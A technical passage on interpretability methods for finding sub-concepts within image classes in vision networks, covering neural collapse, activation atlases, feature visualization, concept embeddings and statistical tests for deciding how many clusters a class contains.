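Airplanes and dogs look very different, which makes the merged labels an easy case. Yang and colleagues tried a harder case with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come with 20 official broader categories such as "aquatic mammals". They trained ResNet-18 on the 20 categories and looked for the original classes inside them. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, while three other invertebrates were more distinct. The original classes separated much better when Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes into 20 labels at random.

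The inside and outside of a cinema may therefore remain distinct in the last layer, while two styles of cinema façade could easily merge.

The network's architecture also matters. DenseNet, another convolutional network, gave results similar to ResNet-18's. VGG, an older design, did not separate the original classes within a merged label even early in training, and Yang and colleagues could not explain why. The learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also affected the strength of the separation. A class that appears as a single group in one trained network may therefore well split in another trained on the same data.

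### Training with randomly divided labels

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two classes, so the network had to assign different labels to two sets of airplanes with no systematic visual difference between them.

Early in training, the activations moved towards ten clusters, one for each original class. Later, they collapsed towards 20 clusters, one for each label. The two halves of a class remained closer to each other than to other classes, though less clearly than before.

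Since the division was random, the network could separate the two sets of airplanes only by memorising individual training images. Groups in the last layer can therefore come from the labels rather than from a visible difference between the images. This can happen in practice if, for instance, two annotation teams name the same object differently and an analyst later combines their images under one heading. New photographs are a good check because the network cannot have memorised them.

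Both experiments suggest the same time course. Visual similarity shapes the activations early in training, and the labels have a stronger effect later.

*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) found a related order in several classifiers trained on ImageNet. The networks learned to separate broad categories in the first epochs and more specific classes later. Collapse late in training then removed information about which classes are related. Airplanes and dogs belong to different broad categories, which might be why they separated so early even with a shared label. By the same reasoning, a subtle sub-concept could take longer to appear, and may never appear if the labels don't distinguish it.

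### Collapse in earlier layers and on harder data

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured NC1, which captures within-class variation, at each layer of three networks trained on five small data sets. In most cases, NC1 fell steadily through the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept moving apart through the later layers. On simple data, a middle layer may therefore have already lost most of this variation. CIFAR-100 was an exception, because its within-class variability did not fall significantly during training. The study used only training images, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for new ones.

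*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric decrease in NC1 for simplified networks without nonlinearities. Each layer multiplies NC1 by the same factor, so with a factor of 0.8, ten layers would reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting value. The total reduction depends mainly on the ratio of the network's depth to its width. Real vision networks are nonlinear, so the result is a reason to expect NC1 to change gradually across their layers, but it doesn't provide a formula for choosing one.

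On large, varied data sets, collapse may be far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) compares results from earlier experiments. The within-class variance was about one ten-thousandth of the between-class variance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but larger than the between-class variance on a subset of ImageNet. Classes such as "grocery store" therefore probably have plenty of variation left to study, even in the last layer.

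### Current encoders

Many current vision encoders are trained without class labels. Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images, for example by training the encoder to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. Such training does not directly push the activations for all images of a class toward a single point.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained encoders with four self-supervised methods, including DINOv2's, for 1,000 epochs. For each pair of classes, they measured the variance along the line between the two class means and divided it by the squared distance between the means. This ratio fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13 during training. The total within-class variance, divided by the same squared distance, fell only modestly. The encoders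 therefore reduced the variation that could cause confusion between classes and kept much of the rest.

The remaining variation might come from sub-concepts, but it might equally come from gradual changes in lighting or camera angle. Luthra and colleagues did not look for separate groups within a class.

More direct evidence comes from BioCLIP 2, an encoder that learns to match photographs of organisms with their species names and wider biological classification. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained it on 214 million images and examined differences that aren't part of the names, such as those between juveniles and adults or males and females. They also trained versions on 1 million, 10 million and 50 million images. With more data, juveniles and adults of the same species became easier to tell apart, and the difference between them became more nearly orthogonal to the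 differences between species.

A species classifier trained only on juveniles also got better at recognising adults, so the encoder still represented the two as related, even though it separated them more clearly. Gu and colleagues explain mathematically why this is possible. When species are well separated, variation orthogonal to the differences between species hardly affects the matching of images with names, so training does little to remove it.

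Gu and colleagues already knew which images showed juveniles. An analyst without that information would have to find the groups first, and the relevant direction might be hard to notice among hundreds of others. BioCLIP 2 also started from a general image-text model, so it may have inherited some of these distinctions rather than learned them from the species data.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best layer of three large encoders depended on the task and was often in the middle of the network. The tasks included classification, answering questions about images, and estimating depth. In their own encoder, which learns from images paired with text, performance on many tasks fell sharply towards the last layer. They did not study splits, but if the last layer is poor for locating objects, it may also be poor for finding sub-concepts that differ in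 layout.

### Which layers and checkpoints to compare

For a first look, I would compare an early-middle layer, a late-middle layer and the last layer before the output. In InceptionV1, mixed4a, mixed4d and mixed5b would be reasonable choices. In a transformer, these could be the layers about a third and two thirds of the way through, and the last layer. If the groups change between two of these layers, checking the layers in between will show where the change happens.

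The comparison should use the same photographs at every layer, including some that the network did not see in training. Clustering each class separately is best, because a small gap can disappear on a map of a thousand classes.

Distances at different layers are not directly comparable, because the activations differ in length and number of dimensions. Yang and colleagues used a ratio that avoids part of this problem in some of their experiments with artificial data. It is the average squared distance between images from different groups in a class, divided by the average squared distance between images from the same group. If both groups have a total variance of *s*² and their means are a distance *g* apart, the ratio is

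(2*s*² + *g*²) / 2*s*² = 1 + *g*²/2*s*²

A ratio of 1 means the groups have the same mean. The ratio doesn't change if the whole class shrinks a hundredfold, so collapse alone does not prevent it from revealing a split.

Irrelevant dimensions can still hide a split. Suppose the activations have 500 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and two groups are 10 apart in one of them. The groups hardly overlap in that dimension, but *s*² is 500 and the ratio is only 1.1. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look at individual directions, not proof that the groups have merged. A ratio above 1 isn't proof of a split either, because the clustering algorithm forms groups that are far apart. It is better to find the groups with one set of photographs and calculate the ratio with another.

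Analysts who train their own network can also save checkpoints, most usefully from the first few epochs, from the point where training accuracy approaches 100 per cent, and from the end. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses collapse as a process that can run on a different timescale from the training loss, so NC1 calculated at each checkpoint is a better guide than the loss to when the activations have settled. Most public models are released with only the final checkpoint, so analysts have to rely on comparing layers.

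The table lists some likely explanations for a change, with a check for each.

| What changes | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of patches in a middle layer merge in a late layer | The network combines parts, as with sand and water | Whether the same photographs have patches in several of the groups |
| Groups of whole photographs in a middle layer merge in the last layer | The network has removed the difference, or it is now small or hidden among other variation | Whether a linear classifier trained on last-layer activations can still tell the groups apart in new photographs |
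| One group in a middle layer becomes two in a late layer | The network distinguishes the kinds only after several steps, or it has memorised a difference in the training labels | Whether new photographs form the same two groups |
| The groups are present from the earliest layers onwards | The photographs differ in something simple, such as colour or background | Whether the groups remain after changing the colour or background |
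| Groups at an early checkpoint merge by the end of training | The shared label has drawn them together | Whether they are still separate in an earlier layer of the final network |

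## Finding the groups inside one class

The groups an analyst finds in a class depend on what each point on the map represents. In a class activation atlas, each point represents one patch of a photograph. In multifaceted feature visualization, each point represents a whole photograph. Local concept embeddings also use one point per photograph, but the point describes what separates the object from its background in that picture. The three methods can therefore divide the same class differently without contradicting each other.

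### Class activation atlases

To make a class activation atlas, one filters the sampled patches by their attributions, then builds the map as before, using t-SNE for the projection.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes two filters. The rank filter keeps an activation if the chosen class is the one it supports most. The magnitude filter keeps an activation if it strongly supports the chosen class, even if it supports another class more. Some invented attributions for the class "snorkel" show the difference, with a threshold of 1 for the magnitude filter:

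| Patch | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Rank filter | Magnitude filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured diving mask | 3.0 | 1.2 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Plain blue water | 0.3 | 0.2 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Fish | 1.5 | 4.0 | Removes it | Keeps it |

With the rank filter, the real atlas for "snorkel" shows ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. Weak background evidence can appear there because the filter ignores attribution strength. Fish often accompany snorkellers, but a patch of fish may support some other class more strongly. Carter and colleagues suggest the magnitude filter for such correlations, and one can also combine the two filters.

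The magnitude filter is usually safer than the rank filter for finding sub-concepts. The windows that support "fireboat" in a middle layer support "streetcar" even more, so a rank filter would remove them from the fireboat atlas. It could remove the apples from "grocery store" for the same reason. The rank filter's advantage is that it needs no threshold.

Neither filter uses the photograph's label, so a patch of water from a picture of a stingray can end up in the snorkel atlas if it supports "snorkel". The atlas therefore shows what the network uses as evidence for a class, which differs somewhat from how the photographs of that class are distributed. Anyone looking for a split should first restrict the sample to photographs with the label, then apply the filter.

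A filter can also produce a gap in a continuous set of activations. Suppose the patches in a class change gradually from open water, through wet skin, to diving masks. If skin has little effect on the score, the magnitude filter removes the middle of the sequence and leaves two groups. To check for this, one can plot the removed activations in grey on the same map.

Even without such gaps, patches tend to separate parts and backgrounds that occur in the same photographs. The ocean and the masks in the snorkel atlas could both come from one kind of picture, a person swimming in the sea. A class activation atlas works well for listing the evidence behind a class, but it is easier to find kinds of photograph by starting with whole photographs.

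### Multifaceted feature visualization

Nguyen and colleagues studied CaffeNet, an eight-layer convolutional network that closely follows the older AlexNet. For each class, they took these steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the 4,096 activations of fc7, the last layer before the class scores.
2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA).
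3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE.
4. Divide the map into ten groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.
5. Average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group.
6. Starting from this blurred average, change the image step by step to increase the activation of the class's output neuron.

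They tried averaging 1, 15, 50, 100 and 200 photographs, and 15 worked best.

For "bell pepper", the ten groups include a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. The "movie theater" class has interiors with rows of seats and a stage, and façades by day and by night. "Pool table" has close-ups of balls on green felt, tables against a white background, and tables in dark rooms. Differences in colour, number, viewpoint and setting can all produce groups, so the ten groups in a class aren't necessarily comparable.

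The network sometimes assigns a synthesised image to a different class from the one it was made for. Two of the images for "grocery store" got "custard apple" and "fig" as their most likely labels, with "grocery store" second. This fits the training photographs, many of which show rows of fruit. A real photograph of produce could get the wrong top label for the same reason. Counting the network's labels for the real photographs in each group would show how often that happens, which the synthetic images can't.

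The synthesised image is not a portrait of its group. In step 6, the program looks for the image

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − *R*(*x*)]

where *a*(*x*) is the activation of the class's output neuron and *R*(*x*) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The average of the 15 photographs isn't part of this formula. It only determines where the search begins, so the image can drift away from the group. An atlas icon is different, because the program tries to match the mean activation of a cell throughout the optimisation.

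Such drift happened with stuffed peppers, which form a group on the map but whose synthesised image looks like a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may not respond to stuffing, that the two kinds of pepper may share too many details, or that whole peppers may be so common that the search tends to produce them. A facet's absence from the synthesised images is therefore not good evidence that the network can't recognise it.

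The drift can still be informative. When the search for "fishing reel" started from a picture of a fish on grass, the program added more fish instead of a reel. This suggests that fish alone raise the score for "fishing reel" in this network.

In another test, Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different groups in varying proportions and started the search from each blend. The search usually produced one facet or the other, not a hybrid. So the output neuron seems to have separate peaks for, say, ostrich heads against the sky and distant ostriches on a plain. Since the search only climbs to a nearby peak, it can't show whether a path of equally good images connects the two.

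### How reliable the ten groups are

Clustering the t-SNE map is the weakest part of the method. Because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, k-means may divide the photographs at a boundary that the projection created. Choosing the number of groups requires separate tests. Nguyen and colleagues set it by hand and call the true number of facets an open question. They also note that the largest group may just be an unstructured remainder that k-means could not subdivide.

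An easy improvement is to cluster the 50-dimensional vectors and use the t-SNE map only to display the result. This removes the distortion of the second projection but not the loss from the first. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and a rare group adds little. If a fraction *p* of the photographs lies at a distance *d* from the rest along some direction, the separation adds

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

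to the variance in that direction. With *d* = 10, two equal groups add 25, while a group of 13 photographs out of 1,300 adds only 0.99. PCA may therefore discard the direction that distinguishes the rare group, even though the group is just as far away.

The method also works for neurons inside the network. For each one, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images that activated it most, out of 50,000 that the network had not seen in training. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and the facets became more diverse from the third layer onwards.

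One neuron in the sixth layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. It may detect "something underwater", or the groups may have been too coarse to separate the animals from the divers. Two other visualization methods didn't settle the question. A neuron that responds to several kinds of picture may still detect a single concept.

### Fitting one vector to each object

A vector for a whole photograph mixes the object with its surroundings. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) use the object's outline to separate the two. They start from Net2Vec, which fits a single concept vector to distinguish, for example, all cars from all backgrounds. They instead fit one vector to each photograph, then look for groups among the vectors.

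A vector fitted to many photographs tends to average out rare kinds, and fitting it to random subsets doesn't help much. If ten of 100 car photographs show a rare kind, a random sample of ten has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least seven of them.

The method needs a mask for each photograph that marks every pixel as object or background. At each position *i* in the layer, the network outputs an activation vector *h*ᵢ. The program multiplies it by a vector of weights *v*, enlarges the resulting grid to 100 × 100, and converts each value to a number *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. A high *s*ᵢ means position *i* probably belongs to the object.

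The program then adjusts *v* so that these predictions agree with the mask. The agreement is

*A*(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*α* *c*ᵢ *s*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)(1 − *c*ᵢ)(1 − *s*ᵢ)]

where *N* is the number of positions, *c*ᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and *α* is the share of the picture outside the mask. (The paper prints this expression as a loss to minimise, which would favour the inverse of the mask, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

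The weight *α* prevents large backgrounds from dominating. Suppose a car covers 1,000 of the 10,000 positions, so that *α* = 0.9. The car has a total weight of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and the background has 0.1 × 9,000 = 900. Predicting "background" everywhere is right for 90 per cent of the positions but achieves only half the maximum agreement.

The final *v* is the local concept embedding of that photograph. It describes the features that distinguish this car from this background, so it still depends on the setting. Fur may be enough to distinguish a cat from a sofa, but if a dog is also on the sofa, the program needs other features. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of a cat beside a monitor, they found other cats with monitors or laptops.

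A group of these vectors can therefore come from the background even though the mask excludes it. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting the same object onto many backgrounds and fitting one vector to all of them, but they leave this for future work.

### Grouping the fitted vectors

Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the vectors in two ways. In one, they reduced them to two dimensions with UMAP and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a sum of oval clouds. Each photograph gets a probability of belonging to each cloud. The ovals can overlap and differ in size, but a single curved group of points may need several of them, so two ovals don't imply a gap between two groups.

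The other way is to build a hierarchy from the original vectors. Each photograph starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two groups whose union least increases the variance within groups. The merges form a tree, which gives a few broad groups when cut near the root and more specific ones when cut further down. This method avoids the distortion of UMAP, but the time and memory it needs grow with the square of the number of photographs.

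The average of the vectors in a group found by either method can serve as a concept vector for that sub-concept and can be used to find similar objects in new photographs.

When Mikriukov and colleagues cut the tree for "car", they found groups of near, middle-distance and distant cars in two object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR. In four classifiers, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin, they found only the near and middle-distance groups. They suggest this is because the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, where the object usually fills much of the picture, and because the classifiers' deeper layers have a low resolution.

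The division by distance is plausible, but the researchers chose where to cut each tree by hand, so the number of groups is partly their decision. The fitting may also contribute to the division. Small masks were a major cause of failed fits, and a poor fit to a distant car could give it an unusual vector even if the network represents it normally. It would help to compare distant cars with near cars shrunk to the same size.

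Photographs with several cars also complicate the grouping, because the mask covers all the cars at once and a street scene gets one vector for both the near and the distant cars. The photographs labelled "person" also formed groups by activity, such as tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. Pose, clothes and setting change together from one of these groups to the next.

### When groups from different classes overlap

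Clustering several classes together can reveal that part of one class belongs with another. In DETR, EfficientNet and Swin, some groups contained cars, buses and trucks. Mikriukov and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that this happened because annotators had sometimes given the same vehicle two labels and because "truck" covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers. Cars and buses were easier to separate from each other, but trucks appeared in the groups of both.

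An analyst who looked at "truck" alone might find several groups but would not learn that some trucks were close to cars. Concept activation regions, which represent a concept as a region instead of a direction, don't capture such overlap well either, because the method relies on the assumption that concepts separate cleanly.

To measure the mixing, Mikriukov and colleagues calculated the purity of the groups, which is the share of photographs that have the most common label in their group. A group of 30 cars, 15 trucks and 5 buses has a purity of 0.6. They used 19 categories from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 20 from PASCAL VOC, which has simpler scenes. For each network, they compared two or three layers from the middle to the end. The table gives the layer with the highest purity:

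| Network | Task | Layer with the highest purity | Purity on MS COCO | Purity on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | Classification | Last | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet | Classification | Last | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| ViT | Classification | Last | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Swin | Classification | Last | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| YOLOv5 | Detection | Before the last | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| DETR | Detection | Before the last | 0.48 | 0.68 |

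In the last layer of DETR, purity fell to 0.22 on MS COCO and 0.30 on PASCAL VOC, so the last layer separates classes reasonably well in these classifiers but poorly in the detectors.

Purity can't show whether a class splits, because it is 1 whether the cars form one group or two, as long as each group contains only cars. The rule that produced the groups in the table also stops dividing a branch of the tree once more than 80 per cent of it has the same label. This is sensible for finding confusion between classes, but it misses sub-concepts inside a branch that contains only cars.

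The third data set contains 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal absent from the networks' training data. In the joint clustering with MS COCO, the capybaras appeared near other animals and were sometimes mixed with bears, most of which had brown fur. A new kind of object can therefore join an existing group because of a shared visual feature, so an analyst can't assume that every member of a group is an example of a known sub-concept.

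The fitted vectors reproduced the masks fairly well. The usual measure of fit is the area where the prediction and the mask overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Excluding Swin, the tested layers averaged between 0.52 and 0.75 on MS COCO and between 0.75 and 0.91 on the capybaras. The earliest Swin layer tested averaged only 0.03 on MS COCO. Groups of vectors from that layer would have little meaning, so it is a good idea to check the fit before clustering.

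### Clustering before projecting

Other methods skip the two-dimensional map and look for groups directly in the activations. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, start with one vector per image. For a convolutional layer, they usually average each neuron's output over all positions in the image, which removes information about where a feature occurs. They divide each neuron's values by its largest absolute value so that neurons with a wide range don't dominate, and then cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN.

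HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave unusual images out of every group. It requires a minimum group size, which Bäuerle and colleagues set to five. They also configured it to return the smallest branches of its cluster tree instead of broader, more stable ones. This makes the groups easier to name but probably increases the number of splits.

In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, one group consists of people holding fish. Almost all ImageNet training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show someone holding one, so the network may have learned the context instead of the fish. The group is a useful warning, but testing this requires photographs of tench under water.

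The groups found depend on how each neuron's activations are summarised. In an early layer of Inception V3, using averages split images with artificial white backgrounds into three groups. Adding the standard deviation put most of these images in one group, while using maximum values grouped them with pictures that merely contained bright areas. A class could therefore seem to split or merge even though the network hasn't changed.

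A small sample can also hide the groups inside a class. For the ImageNet networks, Bäuerle and colleagues generally used 1 per cent of the 1.2 million training images, or about 12 per class. With a minimum group size of five, a class hardly has room for two groups. The method needs no labels to explore a whole layer, but an analyst looking for sub-concepts should select one class and use all its images.

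### Groups that share a subspace

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, define a concept as a low-dimensional subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Their method takes patch vectors from the photographs of a class and approximates each one as a weighted sum of a few others. It strongly links vectors that help to reconstruct each other, then forms groups with spectral clustering, which divides the network where the links are weakest.

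A layer with three neurons might produce the activation vectors (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3). The third is one third of the sum of the first two, so these three belong together. The last two lie on one line through the origin, so each can be reconstructed by scaling the other. By ordinary distance, however, (0, 0, 1) is closer to (1, 1, 0), at 1.73, than to (0, 0, 3), at 2.

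This is useful for concepts that vary in strength or appearance. For "basketball", the method put shirts of different colours into one group and also found heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. A simpler method with one direction per concept did not find the ball. But the method can combine groups that count as a split under the density definition. For example, red shirts and blue shirts could form two dense clusters with a gap between them and still share a subspace.

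For "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues asked for five groups in each of two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. They also estimated how much each group contributed to the class score, with an attribution method called Integrated Gradients:

| VGG16 | Contribution | ResNet50 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livery | 8.0 | Livery and windows | 5.4 |
| Windows | 7.8 | Emergency lights | 3.1 |
| Tyres and underbody | 3.7 | Tyres and underbody | 1.2 |
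| Street | 0.5 | Street | 0.3 |
| Buildings | 0.3 | Sky and background | 0.02 |

These groups are parts of a scene rather than kinds of police van, as one would expect from patches. The emergency lights may hint that the two networks use different strategies, as Vielhaben and colleagues suggest, but the difference could also come from the number of groups. ResNet50 has livery and windows in a single group, which leaves one of its five groups free for the lights. VGG16 might also have a group for the lights if six groups were used. A fair comparison would look for the lights directly in both networks.

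The method also removes outliers before forming the groups. This makes the groups more robust, but a rare sub-concept could disappear at that step.

### Groups of a fixed size

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes a way to group activations in a single pass. The first activation becomes an exemplar. Each later activation joins the nearest exemplar if it is close enough, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The program stops when a whole batch of activations produces no new exemplars.

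An exemplar, unlike an average, is always an activation the model has produced, so researchers can look up the input behind it. Rumbelow tried using moving averages as centres, but they often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data.

The user chooses a distance threshold, which determines the number of groups. In one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B-it, the number of groups ranged from 226 to 18,674 depending on the threshold. This number is therefore not an estimate of the number of concepts. Even a cloud of points with no gaps breaks into many groups if the threshold is small.

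Rumbelow tested the method on language models using AxBench, a test with 500 concepts in which a detector must score texts that contain a concept higher than texts that don't. The test allows labelled examples to be used to choose the best group for each concept. The groups scored 0.937, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best sparse autoencoder scored 0.911, and a classifier trained on labelled activations scored 0.946. This shows that the groups can be meaningful, but the test doesn't measure whether they divide a concept in the right places.

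The groups also depend on the order of the data. When Rumbelow shuffled the activations and matched the groups from different runs, the average cosine between the means of matched groups was 0.80 to 0.83 for the most stable fifth and 0.59 to 0.62 for the least stable fifth. Large groups with widely scattered members are hard to reproduce.

The strongest features determine the first divisions. In Rumbelow's example of English and French colour words, a coarse threshold may produce one group for each colour, and a finer one may then divide each colour by language, but no group represents "French" alone. If the method behaves similarly on photographs of caravans, it might first divide them into beach and forest scenes, and only at a finer threshold divide each setting into outsides and insides, producing four groups.

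### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the labels they need and in the groups they are likely to miss.

| Method | Suitable question | Labels needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation atlas | Which parts and backgrounds raise the score of a class? | None for the filter; class labels to restrict the photographs | Kinds of whole photograph |
| Multifaceted feature visualization | Which views and settings does a class contain, and what excites its output neuron? | Class labels | Rare facets, and facets that the image search abandons |
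| Local concept embeddings | How do examples of an object differ, and which classes overlap? | A mask for every photograph | Differences between several objects in one photograph |
| Neural Activation Patterns | Which images affect a layer similarly? | None; class labels to study one class | Groups smaller than the minimum size, and differences in position |
| Sparse subspace clustering | Which parts vary in appearance but share a few directions? | Class labels | Splits within a shared subspace, and rare patches |
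| Exemplar Partitioning | Which regions of activation space does a large data set use? | None; labelled examples to choose a detector | Weak features that always occur with stronger ones |

Without masks, one would probably start looking for kinds of grocery store by clustering whole photographs before projecting them. Patches from the photographs in each group can then show what distinguishes the groups. If every group contains shelves and people but only one contains parked cars, the cars are a better clue than the shelves.

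Masks are worth the extra work when the location or size of the object matters, as in street scenes. They are less useful for "grocery store", because it is hard to outline a shop when the camera is inside it.

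## Deciding how many groups there are and whether they are real

K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, so the ten groups that Nguyen and colleagues found in each class don't show that each class really contains ten. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013) note in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* that groups found by clustering have sometimes led to scientific discoveries but can also easily be spurious. An analyst therefore needs to know what the clustering would look like if the class had only one group.

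### What a cut explains when there is only one group

A common measure of a clustering is the share of variance it explains, but this share can be high even when the data have no groups. It is the variance of the group means divided by the total variance. Suppose the activations follow a single normal distribution (a bell curve) along one direction, with mean 0 and variance 1. K-means with two groups cuts this distribution at 0. The two halves have means of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and −0.80, so the cut explains 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the variance.

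Now take two equal groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance *a* apart. The total variance is 1 + *a*²/4. K-means cuts halfway between the centres, and the mean of the upper half, measured from the cut, is

*m* = √(2/π) e^(−*a*²/8) + (*a*/2) P(|*Z*| < *a*/2)

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The share explained is *m*² / (1 + *a*²/4), which follows from a formula that Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019) derive in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*. With *a* = 2, *m* is 1.167 and the share is 1.36 / 2 = 68 per cent. With *a* = 4, *m* is 2.017 and the share is 4.07 / 5 = 81 per cent.

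| Data along one direction | Variance explained by the best cut in two | Shape of the density |
|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 64% | One peak |
| Two equal groups, centres 2 apart | 68% | One peak with a flat top |
| Values spread evenly over an interval | 75% | Flat, with no valley |
| Two equal groups, centres 3 apart | 75% | Two peaks, with a valley 64% as high |
| Two equal groups, centres 4 apart | 81% | Two peaks, with a valley 27% as high |

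*Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) proves that the density has two peaks once the centres are more than 2 apart, so the groups 2 apart are just at the limit. Cutting the evenly spread values in half explains as much variance as separating two groups that are 3 apart, even though the evenly spread values have no gap. No fixed threshold for the share of variance explained can therefore identify a split.

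In a finite sample, groups must be further apart for a test to detect them. *Evaluating Spacing Tests of Multi-Modality* (2026) added a second group to 250 values from a normal distribution. With settings near the defaults, the peaks were significant only when the centres were more than 2.8 apart.

Small groups need even more distance. According to *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* (2023), when the centres are 3 apart, the smaller group needs about 20 per cent of the data to have its own peak. The same calculation for centres 4 apart gives about 1.3 per cent. So a rare sub-concept can be a real kind of photograph but appear only as a bulge on the side of the main group.

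*The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends the condition to many dimensions. If both groups have the same shape, the limit is still 2, with the distance measured relative to their spread. If one group is twice as wide as the other in every direction, the limit rises to about 2.4 standard deviations of the narrower group.

### Why the baseline changes in high dimensions

Huang and colleagues give a formula for the share of variance that the best cut in two explains when the data form a single normal cloud:

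(2/π) × *λ*₁ / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*_d)

Here *λ*₁ is the variance along the widest direction, and the denominator is the total variance over all *d* directions. The baseline is 64 per cent with one direction, 0.13 per cent with 500 equally wide directions, and 6.4 per cent if the widest direction holds a tenth of the variance. A cut that explains 20 per cent would be far below the baseline in one dimension but far above it in the last case.

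The baseline is higher still in small samples, because the photographs vary more in some directions by chance. If every direction has a true variance of 1, the largest variance in a sample of *n* photographs with *d* dimensions approaches (1 + √(*d*/*n*))². For 1,300 photographs and 4,096 neurons, as in the CaffeNet layer that Nguyen and colleagues used, this is about 7.7. K-means can split the photographs along such a direction, so it is best to simulate the baseline with the same numbers of photographs and dimensions.

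SigClust tests whether data that appear to form two groups could have come from a single normal distribution. It divides the real data in two with k-means and calculates how much of the variance remains inside the groups. It then estimates the variance along each principal direction, draws many artificial data sets from a single normal distribution with these variances, and divides each of them in the same way. If hardly any of the artificial data sets yield groups as tight as the real ones, the test rejects the single distribution. Huang and colleagues found that the original version reported too many false clusters when the variance along one direction was far larger than the rest, and they corrected this by shrinking the largest variance estimates.

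A rejection means only that the data don't fit a single normal distribution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread or heavy-tailed data might not count as one cluster under this definition. Activations that can't fall below zero are often skewed, so the test could well reject a single cluster for a class with no gap.

The test can also miss real groups. Suppose inside and outside views of caravans are 4 apart along one direction, with a variance of 1 within each group, while brightness varies along another direction. The conditions Chakravarti and colleagues derive imply that k-means separates inside from outside if the variance in brightness is below 5, and bright photographs from dark ones if it is above about 18. In the second case, the test never examines the split between inside and outside.

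Rare groups cause a similar problem. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows kidney cancer data with a clear outlying cluster that k-means did not select when run with either two or three groups. The usual form of SigClust could not confirm this cluster.

### Criteria for the number of groups

Four common criteria make different assumptions about what a group is.

The silhouette compares each point's own group with the nearest other group. If *a* is the point's average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette is

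*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The analyst averages *s* over all points and chooses the number of groups with the highest average. This assumes that the groups are compact and roughly round, and that there are at least two of them, since *b* is undefined for a single group. The silhouette can therefore help the analyst choose between two groups and five, but it can't show that a class doesn't split.

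The size of the average silhouette is also hard to interpret. Values spread evenly over an interval have no separate groups, but cutting the interval in half gives an average silhouette of 0.63. The clearly separate groups in the earlier example, 10 apart in one of 500 dimensions, have a silhouette of only about 0.05, because typical distances are √1,000 ≈ 31.6 within a group and √1,100 ≈ 33.2 between groups.

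The gap statistic compares the data with artificial data that have no groups. For each number of groups *k*, let *W*ₖ be the sum of squared distances from the points to their group centres. The statistic is

Gap(*k*) = average of log *W*ₖ over the artificial data − log *W*ₖ for the real data

The artificial points are usually spread evenly over a box around the real ones. The rule is to choose the smallest *k* whose gap is at least the gap for *k* + 1 minus one standard error. This rule can return a single group, but it favours compact groups, and an evenly filled box is a poor model for a class that forms a long, curved band. Despite its name, the gap doesn't measure empty space between the groups.

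The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies to Gaussian mixtures, such as those that Mikriukov and colleagues fitted to their vectors. It is

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *n*

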